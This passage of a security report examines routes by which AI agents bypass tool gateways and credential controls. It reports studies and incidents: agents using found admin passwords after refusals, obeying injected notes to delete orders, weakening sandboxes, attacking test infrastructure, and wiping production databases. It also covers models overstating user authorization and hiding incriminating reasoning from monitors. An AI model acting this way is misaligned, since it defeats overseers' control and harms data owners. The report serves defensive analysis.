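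The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing resources as missing and started to create duplicates. Grigorev stopped the process, told the agent to delete the duplicates, and copied over an archive containing the old state file so the agent could compare the two sets of resources. Grigorev did not notice when the agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production platform.

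The agent then wrote that it would use Terraform's destroy command, because Terraform had created the duplicates. Grigorev thought this was logical and let the command run. It deleted the production database, its network, its servers and its automated snapshots. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that was not visible in Grigorev's account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One recovered table had 1,943,200 rows. Fortune (2026) also reported the incident.

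In this account, DataTalks.Club had no tool gateway, but one in front of the database would not have helped. A rule against deleting tables applies to statements sent to the database, and the deletion went through the cloud provider. The provider recorded the request, but the gateway would not have. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) lists two similar deletions, at Replit in July 2025 and PocketOS in April 2026, which also happened through the platform or infrastructure around the database.

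Infrastructure tools can disclose data as well as destroy it. Anyone who can restore a backup into a new database may be able to read the records there, even if access to the original is restricted. One of Grigorev's new safeguards does this for a legitimate purpose. Every night, an automated process builds a database from the latest backup and queries it to check that it works.

### Exports, backups, caches and logs

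Grigorev's nightly database and additional backups protect against another deletion, but they also add places where someone could read the data. A copy often has its own permissions, which may not change when the owner tightens the rules on the original.

Kaya and colleagues built a fictional shop for their experiments, and it shows how far a business's data can spread. Besides customers, orders and payments, the shop has support notes, an audit log, a cache, search indexes, message streams and analytics. It also keeps a full copy of the orders table alongside the original. In one task, the researchers listed the tables that the shop's application uses and told the agent to remove everything else. The copy was not on the list, so a gateway policy based on the same list would not have covered it either.

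An agent can also make copies of the data. The terminal agent that Bechard and colleagues tested can save large responses to files and search them there. If an agent saves the result of a governed lookup and the file remains, it can read the data later without another call, even if the user has since lost access. The gateway's log would show only the original lookup.

### Other agents

An agent with narrow access may be able to get the data by asking an agent with wider access. It needs only a shared folder or a way to message the other agent, not a credential for the backend. If the second agent uses the gateway, the log records a permitted call under that agent's name. The log identifies who started the request only if the system passes that information along, as Snap's tokens do for the person behind a call.

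A gateway may not cover exchanges between agents. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a gateway built into an operating system. The paper places collusion through shared memory outside the gateway's scope, because the gateway checks calls and does not inspect the data that agents share.

The other agent may be one that the organisation did not set up. Canale and Soulis point out that agents leave behind scripts, automations and tool servers, some of which are agents themselves. An inventory of approved agents would not include them.

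### Code that runs inside the backend

An agent can also use a permitted tool to create code that reaches data its tools don't expose. Bechard and colleagues examined 2,914 runs by tool-only agents, checking every request that changed something. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the agent created a "script include", which is code that ServiceNow stores and runs on its own servers with the privileges of the agent's credential. By running this code, the agent reached data that none of its 83 tools exposed.

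None of the tasks contained an attack. The agents may have improvised because their tools were inadequate. Of the 330 ServiceNow tasks, 210 required something the catalogue did not offer.

This route requires both a tool that accepts code and a credential with more access than the other tools use. The experiment had no policy gateway. A gateway would have received the call that created the script and could have logged the code, but not what the code read, because the reading happened inside ServiceNow. Bechard and colleagues say the workaround is harder to audit than the request it replaced. By Li and colleagues' definition of closure, the route is open even though every call passes through the gateway, because the gateway authorizes the script's creation and nobody authorizes the reading of the data.

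Some database clients can run shell commands, and some database servers can run scripts. Kaya and colleagues ran their agent in a process without a shell partly because it could have used these features to escape the restricted accounts they wanted to test.

### Why it is hard to count the routes

Even a system's developer can miscount the paths an agent has into it. Son wrote Anima OS, an experimental operating system that runs agents in a sandbox and has a gateway in its kernel, the most privileged part of the system. The first version of the paper *Governed MCP* claimed that the gateway mediated all 123 paths from agents to the system. Son withdrew that claim in the July 2026 revision, after a rebuilt test found 59 paths, of which the gateway mediated 43.

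| Kind of path | Total | Mediated | No check needed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions offered to sandboxed agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| All paths | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

Of the 16 paths without mediation, Son considers ten harmless, because five only read information such as the list of available tools and five touch no protected resource. The other six are system calls that do reach protected resources. They store and fetch data, read and write entries in a key-value store, and send and receive messages. Son plans to add checks to them in a later version, but for now 6 of the 49 paths that need a check (12%) do not have one.

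The sandbox is supposed to prevent agents from making system calls directly, so the six open paths matter most for software that runs outside it. Son's count also omits several possible ways to bypass the gateway, including flaws in the kernel or the sandbox and information leaks through timing. One person had written the whole system Son examined and could inspect all of its code. Few deployers have that advantage, since a company's agent usually depends on software from many suppliers.

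Li and colleagues looked for routes by mapping everything their agent could use, including tools, the programs those tools start, and places where files are stored. They then ran 1,628 tests for ways to bypass the checks and found 11. Four involved programs started by other programs, three involved the handling of file paths, and four involved alternative or fallback routes. None of the 220 attempts at direct access succeeded, so testing only direct access would have missed all 11 bypasses. The researchers did not claim that the affected routes were closed.

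Routes also change over time. In tests by Canale and Soulis, a single scan had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an agent that ran intermittently. A deployer who inventories the routes only once may miss a tool server that runs for a few minutes a day, or one that a developer installs the following week.

### The retailer's route table

The invented retailer already knows about its agent's customer lookup, raw SQL tool, shell, password file and nightly export. Suppose it checks each class of route and finds six more routes that could lead to payment data. In the table, "governed" means the gateway applies the rule against disclosing payment data, and "open" means it does not.

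| Route | Data reached | Credential needed | Governed or open | Logged or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer lookup through the gateway | One customer's record, with payment fields masked | The agent's gateway token | Governed | Yes, by the gateway |
| Raw SQL tool, after a person confirms | Anything the tool's database account can read, including card numbers | The agent's gateway token; the tool holds the database login | Open: the gateway checks for confirmation but not which fields the statement reads | Yes: the gateway logs the statement |
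| Shell, connecting directly to the database | Full customer records, including card numbers | The password in the workspace file | Open | Not by the gateway; by the database if its logging is on |
| Nightly export | All customer records, up to a day old | None beyond access to the file | Open | No |
| Second tool server, which a developer added for the ticket system | Complaints, including card numbers that customers typed | A token in the server's configuration | Open | Not by the gateway; perhaps by the server |
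| Staff member's logged-in browser | Whatever that person can see in the order system | The browser's existing session | Open | Not by the gateway; by the order system, under the person's name |
| Cloud administration tool | Database backups | A cloud key on the agent's machine | Open | Not by the gateway; by the cloud provider |
| Application's error logs | Fragments of customer and payment records | None beyond access to the files | Open | No |
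| Finance department's agent | Payment records | None for the data; only a way to message that agent | Open to the support agent | In part: the gateway logs the finance agent's call under its own name |
| Automation scripts in the order system, created through a permitted tool | Anything the tool's account can read | The agent's gateway token; the tool holds the order system login | Open | In part: the gateway logs the script's creation but not what it reads |

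The gateway applies the payment-data rule on only one of the ten routes. It creates log entries for three of the open routes, but only the SQL entry shows what the support agent asked to read.

The table covers only reading payment data, so the retailer would need a second table for issuing refunds. The second table would leave out the export, the backups and the error logs unless they contained a usable credential, because having a copy of a payment record does not let an agent issue a refund. The retailer would have to check whether each remaining route reaches the payment service.

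## Do agents take the other routes when they are open?

Agents sometimes take other routes when they are open, and how often they do so depends mainly on the situation. Measured rates range from fewer than one in 10,000 model responses in ordinary use to 64% of test runs that began with a blocked task. An agent may leave the governed route for any of four reasons, and most evidence can show only one or two of them.

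To illustrate all four, suppose a staff member asks the invented retailer's support agent about a disputed payment, and the gateway's customer lookup masks the payment fields.

| Cause | What the retailer's agent might do | What evidence can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience | Query the database from the shell without trying the lookup | The agent picks the open route before anything has refused it |
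| Refusal or failure | Try the lookup, find the fields masked, then turn to the password file | The agent changes route after an error or refusal, and does so less often without one |
| Injection | Open the nightly export because a customer's message told it to | The agent had read the message, and its action matches the instruction |
| Knowing transgression | Use the password after reading a rule that forbids it | The agent had met the rule, and its conduct, reasoning or internal state suggests that it understood it |

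The causes can overlap. An agent that reads why it was refused and carries on anyway is both reacting to the refusal and crossing a limit it knows about. Different causes also call for different responses. For example, a better tool makes the open route less attractive, but it does not stop a hostile message from sending the agent there.

### Using the easier route

In the plainest example of an agent taking another route for convenience, Kodathala tested two agent programs with their built-in tools left on. The model used those tools and never went through aiAuthZ, even though it had met no refusal and no attacker was involved.

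Kodathala reports this in one sentence, without the number of trials, the names of the models or the instructions they received. The test shows that a model can ignore a working gateway, but not how often this happens. The result would be more worrying if the model had been told to use the gateway, but we don't know whether it was. In another test, aiAuthZ refused a forbidden shell call from a real installation of OpenClaw. Kodathala did not run the full attack on an unprotected machine because it could have done harm, so the test does not show what an agent would have tried after the refusal.

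Agents may keep taking other routes for convenience. They tend to complete more tasks with a shell than with ready-made tools, so training that rewards completed tasks could strengthen their habit of using a shell.

### Agents with restricted database accounts

The largest controlled test of refusal is the study by Kaya and colleagues, published in November 2026. They ran 9,468 trials with agents built on six small open-weight models, using nine database engines: PostgreSQL, MySQL, SQLite, ClickHouse, Apache Cassandra, MongoDB, Valkey, Apache Kafka and OpenSearch. Five of the models have 4 to 12 billion parameters, and the sixth has 35 billion but uses only about 3 billion at a time. Four of the six models ran the full set of tasks and account for 8,244 of the trials.

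Each agent had 15 turns and could run statements, list the tables and write a final report. The requests sounded routine, but each involved a hazard that the prompt did not mention. For example, one request was to free disk space, and another was to clean up a staging area (where developers test changes) that sat beside the live data.

The agents used two kinds of account. The default account came from the vendor's quick-start guide and often had full administrator rights. The least-privilege account could read and change the shop's data, but on most engines it could not delete or empty a whole table. SQLite has no user accounts, so it ran only in its default form. The experiment had no tool gateway, and the database itself rejected commands the account wasn't allowed to run.

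For the least-privilege trials, the researchers planted an administrator's name and password in a settings table. To test whether a blocked agent would use them, they built one task that required removing an unused audit log, which the agent's account did not permit. Before the experiment, they registered the hypothesis that agents would use the administrator's login in more than 10% of these trials.

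Agents did not use the password in any of the 288 trials, but this is little evidence of restraint because they never found it. They queried the settings table in only three trials, and the password never appeared in a tool's output. But in 127 trials (44%), the agent guessed an administrator identity and tried to log in with it. This happened on every engine that had accounts, and the databases refused every attempt.

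The credential did turn up in other tasks. It appeared in a tool's output in 106 of the 4,032 least-privilege trials with the four main models, and the agent then used it in 24 of those. In 23 of the 24, the database had already refused something the agent tried.

One task asked for a new field that the restricted account could not add. The credential appeared in 33 trials of that task, and agents used it in 18. Across all the other tasks, it appeared in 73 trials, and agents used it in six. The credential was just as easy to use in either case, which suggests that agents used it because they were blocked rather than because it was convenient. The comparison is not clean, however, because the tasks differed in other ways. In the new-field task, the user had asked for exactly the change that the database blocked.

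Of the 24 uses, 22 changed something. Most of these added the requested fields, but two caused permanent losses, when agents deleted a MongoDB database and a copy of the orders table in OpenSearch. Qwen3.5-9B used the credential in 20 of the 70 trials where it saw it, and Gemma-4-12B in 4 of 34. Ministral-3-8B saw it twice and did not use it, and Granite-4.1-8B never saw it.

In a further 2,916 trials on MariaDB, Redis and Elasticsearch, agents used another route nine more times, always on MariaDB. One of these was in the audit-log task. After the refusal and four failed guesses, the agent found the password, deleted the table and said so plainly in its report.

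Only the audit-log result tests a hypothesis that the researchers registered in advance. They counted credential use in the other tasks after seeing the first results, and found that their scoring software had missed four uses on Cassandra. The counts are straightforward, since a statement either succeeded under the planted login or did not, but any pattern across tasks or models is exploratory.

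### What least privilege and a denylist prevented

The researchers measured damage by marking every fiftieth record in the live data as protected. They counted a loss if any protected record was still missing or wrongly altered after they tried the engine's own recovery features. The table shows the share of trials with a loss for the four main models, and nearly every figure is based on 432 trials. The last two columns leave out losses that affected only a backup copy of the orders table, a distinction the researchers added after the experiment.

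| Engine | Any protected record lost, default | Any protected record lost, least privilege | Original record lost, default | Original record lost, least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
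| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | not applicable | 6.2% | not applicable |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0.0% |

By the measure chosen in advance, least privilege reduced losses on six of the eight engines where it applied. Repeats of the same task tended to have similar outcomes, and after the researchers adjusted for this, only the reductions on Valkey and Kafka remained clear. The default account's losses were also less serious than they look. In 215 of the 392 trials with losses under that account, only the backup copy was lost, often because the task told the agent to remove everything that was not on a list.

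Least privilege helped protect original records where it blocked the operation that caused the losses. On Valkey, nearly all the losses came from commands that empty a whole database, and the restricted account could not run them. On PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse, the restricted account could still delete or alter individual records, and the losses hardly changed.

Some agents switched from a forbidden operation to a permitted one. In the disk-space task, after the database blocked an attempt to delete or empty a table, the agent deleted rows from the same table in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. This is a small case of missing closure, since the restriction blocked one statement but allowed another with much the same effect. The agent may have just been trying the next way to free space, without intending to evade the restriction. This count was also made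 after the main results.

The researchers tested a denylist separately, with scripts instead of agents. A denylist is a filter that blocks statements matching known destructive patterns, much as a gateway might inspect the text of a raw SQL call. They ran a library of 22 mistakes on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. The table leaves out SQLite because least privilege does not apply to it. It counts only the cases that caused permanent loss without protection.

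| Type of mistake | Prevented by least privilege | Prevented by the stronger denylist |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a table or other object | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Deleting many records | 3 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Overwriting many records | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Changing the structure of a table | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Deleting a table with a found credential | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Cleaning up live data instead of staging data | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
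| Wiping everything | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Writing a statement in a form the denylist misses | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Deleting a table inside a transaction meant to be undone | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Least privilege cannot stop an agent from using a credential it finds, because the credential carries its own permissions. The denylist stopped the three credential cases only because each one deleted a table. It would not have detected an agent using the same credential to read card numbers.

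These scores probably overstate how well the denylist works. The same people wrote the denylist and the library of mistakes in the same week, and they also published bypasses that defeat it. Least privilege scored perfectly on structural changes by definition, because the restricted account has no right to make them. Using both together prevented at least as much as either alone in every category.

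In the scripted tests, a basic backup undid every loss of protected records on all four engines. But on MySQL and MariaDB, restoring the shop's data left behind an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created. An organisation could recover its records after an incident and still have a new open route into the database.

The agents' own reports did not reliably show what had happened. At least a fifth of the damaging trials ended without a usable report from the agent, usually because it had run out of turns.

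Kaya and colleagues ran all of these agents on a laptop with small, compressed models, so the rates do not transfer directly to the models that most companies deploy. On Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, no main model completed half of the simple control tasks, so a low rate there may only mean that the agent could not use the database. A frontier model would probably be better at searching for a credential, but its developer may also have trained it more thoroughly to accept a refusal. The study does not settle which effect would be larger. Among the three Qwen models, which ranged from 4 to 35 billion parameters, size made no clear difference to the share of trials with losses.

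### Coding agents on a shared computing cluster

Agents also react to refusals in everyday work. In *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026) monitored a Harvard University computing cluster from July 7 to August 1, 2026. People and agents share accounts there, so the researchers attributed a process to an agent if a known agent program, such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Copilot, had started it directly or through another process.

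When these agents ran into a permission error, a failed security check or a missing package, they sometimes weakened a safeguard instead of fixing the problem. They opened files to every user, turned off certificate checks, retried commands with administrator privileges and widened their own sandboxes. They also worked around the cluster's rules, for example by running heavy computation on the shared login machines. The researchers observed one server that exposed the cluster to the public internet without a password.

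This is good evidence that widely used agents respond to errors by trying to get more access, but Zheng and colleagues do not count the retries with higher privileges or say how many succeeded. Their monitor recorded processes but not conversations, so some users may have asked for these steps.

Agents force-deleted files about 101 times per user, compared with 18 for people working by hand. That difference alone does not show that the agents were reckless, because they also issued commands at about 20 times the human rate.

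### Frontier models that meet a barrier

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares that model, released in September, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Several of the tests measure what the model does when it meets a barrier. The results in the first three rows of the table are at maximum reasoning effort, and those in the last row are without the confirmation policy that users normally get.

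| Situation | Behaviour counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewing model has just denied a command | Retrying a similar command or bypassing the reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| The environment has denied access or shown a warning | Looking for another way to do the blocked task | 64% | 19% |
| A security problem is extremely hard or impossible | Attacking the test's own infrastructure for an answer | 55.4% | 0% |
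| Office work is full of pitfalls but has a safe way to finish | Circumventing a restriction | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The access-warning test most closely resembles a gateway's refusal, and even the better model looked for a way around the warning in about one run in five. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without outer safeguards that might have stopped many of the attempts. OpenAI built both this test and the denied-command test after it finished training Astra, so neither could have been part of the model's training.

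The security test followed the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI agent working on problems from the same benchmark accessed a third party's system. No rule in the test forbade attacking the surrounding infrastructure, although a well-behaved model should recognise that the infrastructure is off limits. The result therefore shows what Sol did when the legitimate route failed, without showing that Sol understood this limit. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident.

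Circumvention was rare in the office tasks, where the agent could always finish safely. This fits the idea that agents have much less reason to look for another route when a permitted one works. The ServiceNow agents that wrote their own server code may be the opposite case, since their catalogue often lacked a tool the task required. But OpenAI's tests differed in many respects, so the comparison is only suggestive.

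### Following instructions in the data

To test injection, Kaya and colleagues asked agents to summarise the newest support notes. One note told automated assistants to delete every cancelled order first and not to mention it. Agents read the note in 230 of 612 trials and deleted orders in 81 of those, about a third. On the four SQL engines, the share was between 35% and 48%. The researchers had not planned to separate the trials in which agents read the note, so these rates are exploratory as well.

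Least privilege made almost no difference. On PostgreSQL, agents followed the note in 11 of 36 trials with either account, because both accounts could delete orders. The test shows that text in the data can determine what an agent does, but the agents acted through their own permitted access. It does not measure whether they would also have opened another route if asked.

OpenAI's message-board test addresses that question more directly. An agent with a browsing task and no internet connection could find a simulated message board in its browser's local storage. Posts on the board urged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed such instructions in 52% of runs. Astra used the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. The developers had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the rates do not measure how often it occurs in ordinary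 work.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, tried 1,810 hidden-instruction attacks on both models. It estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed at 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra. Astra is harder to redirect, but an attacker who can keep trying still has a realistic chance of succeeding.

### Crossing a limit the model understood

Knowingly breaking a rule is the hardest cause to establish, because it requires evidence of what the model understood. A clear prohibition makes this easier. In OpenAI's denied-command test, the refusal message included an instruction to avoid substantively similar actions, and in most of its failures Sol tried one anyway. In 0.3% of runs, Sol went further and exploited a gap in the reviewer's configuration. Even with such an instruction, a model might misjudge which commands count as similar.

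Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as quoted by a commenter on Hacker News, reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to further a user's goals. It adds that analyses of the model's internal workings indicate "that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". This is the most direct evidence for the fourth cause, although it concerns reckless actions in general, not only ways around a control.

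An agent that breaks an unclear rule can look defiant. MindStudio, which sells software for building agents, describes simulated security exercises in which Astra went outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs. After the researchers made the rules more explicit, it did so in 2 of 500. If the only change was the wording, most of the original breaches came from ambiguity. The two remaining breaches show that OpenAI's zero counts do not hold in every setting.

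An agent can also take an open route because it is mistaken about its environment. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security exercises. IT Brief reports that the developers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection live. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found the three incidents in six of them.

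Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes one of these cases, in which a research model could not reach its intended target, scanned about 9,000 others and compromised one company's application. But during part of the testing, the same model stopped its attack after recognising that it was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise.

SecurityWeek describes a case that Anthropic disclosed later. Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its target, which made the exercise impossible. It then tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test prevented it from leaving. It found a route to the internet, entered a third party's system and used a password stored there to gain administrator access.

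The model believed that this system was part of the exercise, so the case is better evidence of a failed route than of a model knowingly breaking the rules. Anthropic still judged the conduct in these incidents misaligned, because the models had discounted signs that the systems were real.

Kaya and colleagues' study also includes a task in which agents respected a limit. They were told about a freeze on changes and asked only to count cancelled orders, and none changed anything in 612 trials. But counting requires no changes, so the agents could complete the task without breaking the freeze.

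### Rates in ordinary use

Anthropic found much lower rates when monitoring its own staff's work than in the tests. It caught Claude Opus 5 occasionally trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and more rarely trying to access a service illegitimately. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the model responses it monitored, which is similar to the rate for Mythos 5.

For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again reports a rate below 0.01%. The model sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, in some cases by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic also found the model less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit constraints. In both models, the behaviour was aimed at finishing the user's task, not at a goal of the model's own.

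These rates are compatible with OpenAI's 64% because the denominators differ. Anthropic divides by all monitored responses, in most of which the model probably met no barrier, while OpenAI divides only by runs that began with one. If a deployer's gateway refuses many calls, its agents will more often face barriers like those in OpenAI's runs. Even a rate of 0.01% would mean 100 events in every million responses. Anthropic's rates also exclude any events its monitors missed.

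OpenAI estimated the change between its models by simulating more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra drew about 53% fewer flags than Sol for more serious misbehaviour. It still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval, or gave automated processes broader permissions than they needed. OpenAI judged these runs by reading the model's written reasoning, and it also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information. Some of the drop in flags could therefore reflect misbehaviour that was harder to see.

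Newer models do not always behave better. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, cites OpenAI's documentation in reporting that Sol took unauthorized actions more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, including moving credentials without permission. Astra then reversed that trend. Switching to a newer model may therefore make agents either more or less likely to stay on the governed route.

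## What happens when a credential exists outside the gateway?

Many routes around a gateway depend on a password or token that works without the gateway. An agent that obtains one can send requests straight to the backend, which will accept them because it checks only the credential.

When the invented retailer's agent logs in to the database from its shell, the login doesn't show whether a gateway approved the query. If the gateway's customer lookup uses the same account, the database's log will show the same name for queries from the shell and the gateway.

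*MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study of MCP servers that connect to databases, describes this as a gap between the identity of the account that logs in and the identity of the program that sends the query. The two match only if every program has its own account. If a reporting tool and a maintenance tool share an account that may delete tables, the database will let the reporting tool delete them too.

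### What a credential can be bound to

A bearer token works for anyone who has a copy. The issuer of a credential can attach conditions so that a copy alone is not enough, and each condition stops a different kind of misuse.

| Binding | What the backend checks | What it stops | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (bearer token) | That the token is valid | Use of invented tokens | Use by anyone with a copy |
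| Key | That the sender also holds a matching private key | Use of a token copied from a file, message or log | Use by any program that can sign with the key |
| Audience | That the issuer meant the token for this service | Use of the token at a different service | Any permitted use at the named service |
| Network origin | That the request comes from a permitted address | Use from another machine | Use by any program on the permitted machine |
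| Short lifetime | That the token has not expired | Use of an old copy | Use before it expires |

Operators can undo a binding for convenience. The documentation for LiteLLM, an open-source gateway for calls to AI models and tools, describes a case where this could happen. A user's token may name the gateway as its audience, while the server behind the gateway expects a token that names the server. The operator could have the identity provider widen the audience until both accept the token, but that one bearer token would then give access to several resources. The documentation recommends exchanging the token for a new one that names only the server.

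Binding a credential preserves the gateway's guarantee only if it ties the credential to the gateway. Binding the database password to the agent's own machine would stop a thief elsewhere from using it, but the agent still could, because its shell runs on that machine. The retailer could instead have the database accept the account only from the gateway's address, or only with a private key that the gateway alone holds, so that the agent couldn't log in with the password in the workspace.

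A short token lifetime protects less against an agent than against a thief who finds an old file, because an agent can find a token and use it within seconds.

### Where secrets end up

Configuration files are the most common place to find a credential. *AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a typical team that runs several agents and copies model keys and MCP credentials into each agent's configuration file, on every laptop and on the machines that automatically build and test code. Anyone who obtains one of those files also has the credentials in it.

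Developers also leave secrets in source code. Ma and colleagues identified 272 MCP servers that work with SQL databases among 10,862 servers in two public collections. They could retrieve the code for 254 and found hardcoded credentials in 46 (18.1%). Those 46 contained 252 passwords and 83 complete connection strings, which combine a database's address with a login. The researchers excluded placeholders and examples that could not work, but the count does not show how many of the passwords still open a live database.

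Databases can also hold credentials. In the trials by Kaya and colleagues, some agents used an administrator password they came across in an application's settings table.

Once an agent reads a secret from any of these places, the secret is in the model's context, and the agent can repeat it in a reply, put it in an outgoing message, or save it to memory and read it again in a later session. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tracked secrets along these paths in OpenClaw and two related programs, which run continuously on a user's computer with lasting access to files, tools and credentials. They planted uniquely marked credentials in the workspace, ran 406 attack tasks, and checked nine output channels for the markers.

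Across the three programs and five models, between 20% and 70% of attacks succeeded. Malicious plug-ins succeeded every time on the programs without added defences, whichever model was used. These plug-ins run inside the agent's program with its privileges, so a well-behaved model does not protect against them.

One of the channels was the log. In OpenClaw, "gateway" means the background program that hosts the model and its tools, and it keeps log files. If a tool call contains a password and the log stores the call unredacted, the password can leak from the log too. Niu and colleagues found that the designs they examined lacked redaction, access control and integrity protection for these logs. Their concern is sensitive text that stays on disk where an agent or an intruder can read it, not detailed logging itself, which helps auditors. The success rates above combine many kinds of attack,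 so they do not show how often leaks came from the log.

A tool gateway has the same problem because keeping a complete record is one of its main purposes. Pogorelec notes that the demonstration version of one open-source gateway, from the security company Tuskira, stores up to 1 MiB of each model request and each response, including any prompts and code the agents send. One setting turns this off. The retailer could log the tool, the caller and the decision while masking arguments and results that might contain secrets, but pattern masking would miss some secrets, as it does in customers' complaints.

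### How much a leaked database credential permits

A leaked credential is more dangerous if it permits more than its original task required. Ma and colleagues compared the permissions specified in the setup instructions of 254 servers with the operations in each server's code. For 207 servers (81.5%), the instructions specified a higher class of access than the code appeared to need. Forty-seven servers had instructions that specified full administrative rights, and the code for 31 of those contained only statements that read or add records. The instructions for one server recommended using an administrator's account to read three tables of metadata.

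The comparison covers only operations visible in the code. A server that runs whatever SQL a model writes may need permissions that the researchers could not see, so the 81.5% could include some justified requests.

The researchers also demonstrated an attack on a server that was meant only to read reports but had a credential with administrative rights. Hostile text in the agent's context led the server to delete a table of users' names and email addresses. The database's audit log recorded an administrative operation by a valid account and did not show that the server was only supposed to read.

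Their remedy, MAP, adds a check on the computer where the server runs. The deployer assigns each server process a ceiling, which can be read-only, write or admin. MAP identifies the process behind each outgoing query, works out what class of operation the query is, and applies this rule:

*Allow ⇔ class of the operation ≤ ceiling of the process*

Under MAP, a read-only server cannot delete a table, even with an administrator's password. MAP enforced this limit in every combination the researchers tested, and they ran it with 123 working servers. It added 28 microseconds to the average query and reduced median throughput by 13.6%.

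MAP would do little about the retailer's password file. The design assumes the tool server and the database share a computer, and it covers only the processes the deployer has chosen to monitor, so it would not cover a shell on another machine. It also leaves finer access decisions to the database, so a read-only process could still read card numbers if its account had access to them.

### The PocketOS deletion

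On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental companies. PocketOS's founder published an account the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), and an employee of Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, later gave Railway's side (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

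According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, searched for a token that would let it do so, and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account, including the power to delete storage volumes. The agent sent one request to Railway's API, which deleted the volume holding the production database without asking for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The volume's backups were stored on the same volume, so they were deleted too.

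When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. It also acknowledged a rule against running destructive commands unless asked. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the written rules did not prevent the deletion.

The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restarted from it, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the rest.

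Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper also said 30 minutes, but counted from when he and Crane connected. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and that the agent's request had made the backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard.

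The two accounts disagree about whether Railway let users limit a token's access. Crane wrote that it did not, so every token had full power over the account. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens that already existed, for a single workspace or for a single project and environment, as well as a sign-in system for outside applications with permissions that the user grants. But Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required.

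A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. Abdelwahab describes workspace and project tokens as limited in where they work, but doesn't mention limits on what they can do there. A token restricted to staging could not have deleted the production volume. But if PocketOS needed to manage domains in production, a token for the production project might still have been able to delete the production database.

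Railway's dashboard already let users restore deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the API request that the agent used deleted them immediately. Railway therefore offered two routes to the same effect with different protection, which is a failure of closure in its own product. Railway (2026) announced on May 1 that deletions through the API would also be reversible for 48 hours, and Abdelwahab says the delay now covers the backups too. The delay helps only with destruction. If the agent had used the token to copy customers' records to an outsider, nobody could have undone the disclosure.

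Railway also offers agents an MCP server with a fixed set of tools, short-lived tokens and access only to the projects a user selects. Abdelwahab writes that, with these tools, it is "not possible for an agent to go rogue". That is true at most of calls through the server, because an agent that finds an old account-wide token on the disk can call the API directly, as this one did.

### How a credential broker works

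Tuskira's gateway, as Pogorelec describes it, includes a credential broker. The retailer's customer lookup would work like this:

1. An administrator puts the order system's token in the gateway's encrypted store and gives the agent a separate gateway key, which the order system does not accept.
2. The agent requests a lookup and sends its gateway key with the name of a profile, which determines the tools it may use.
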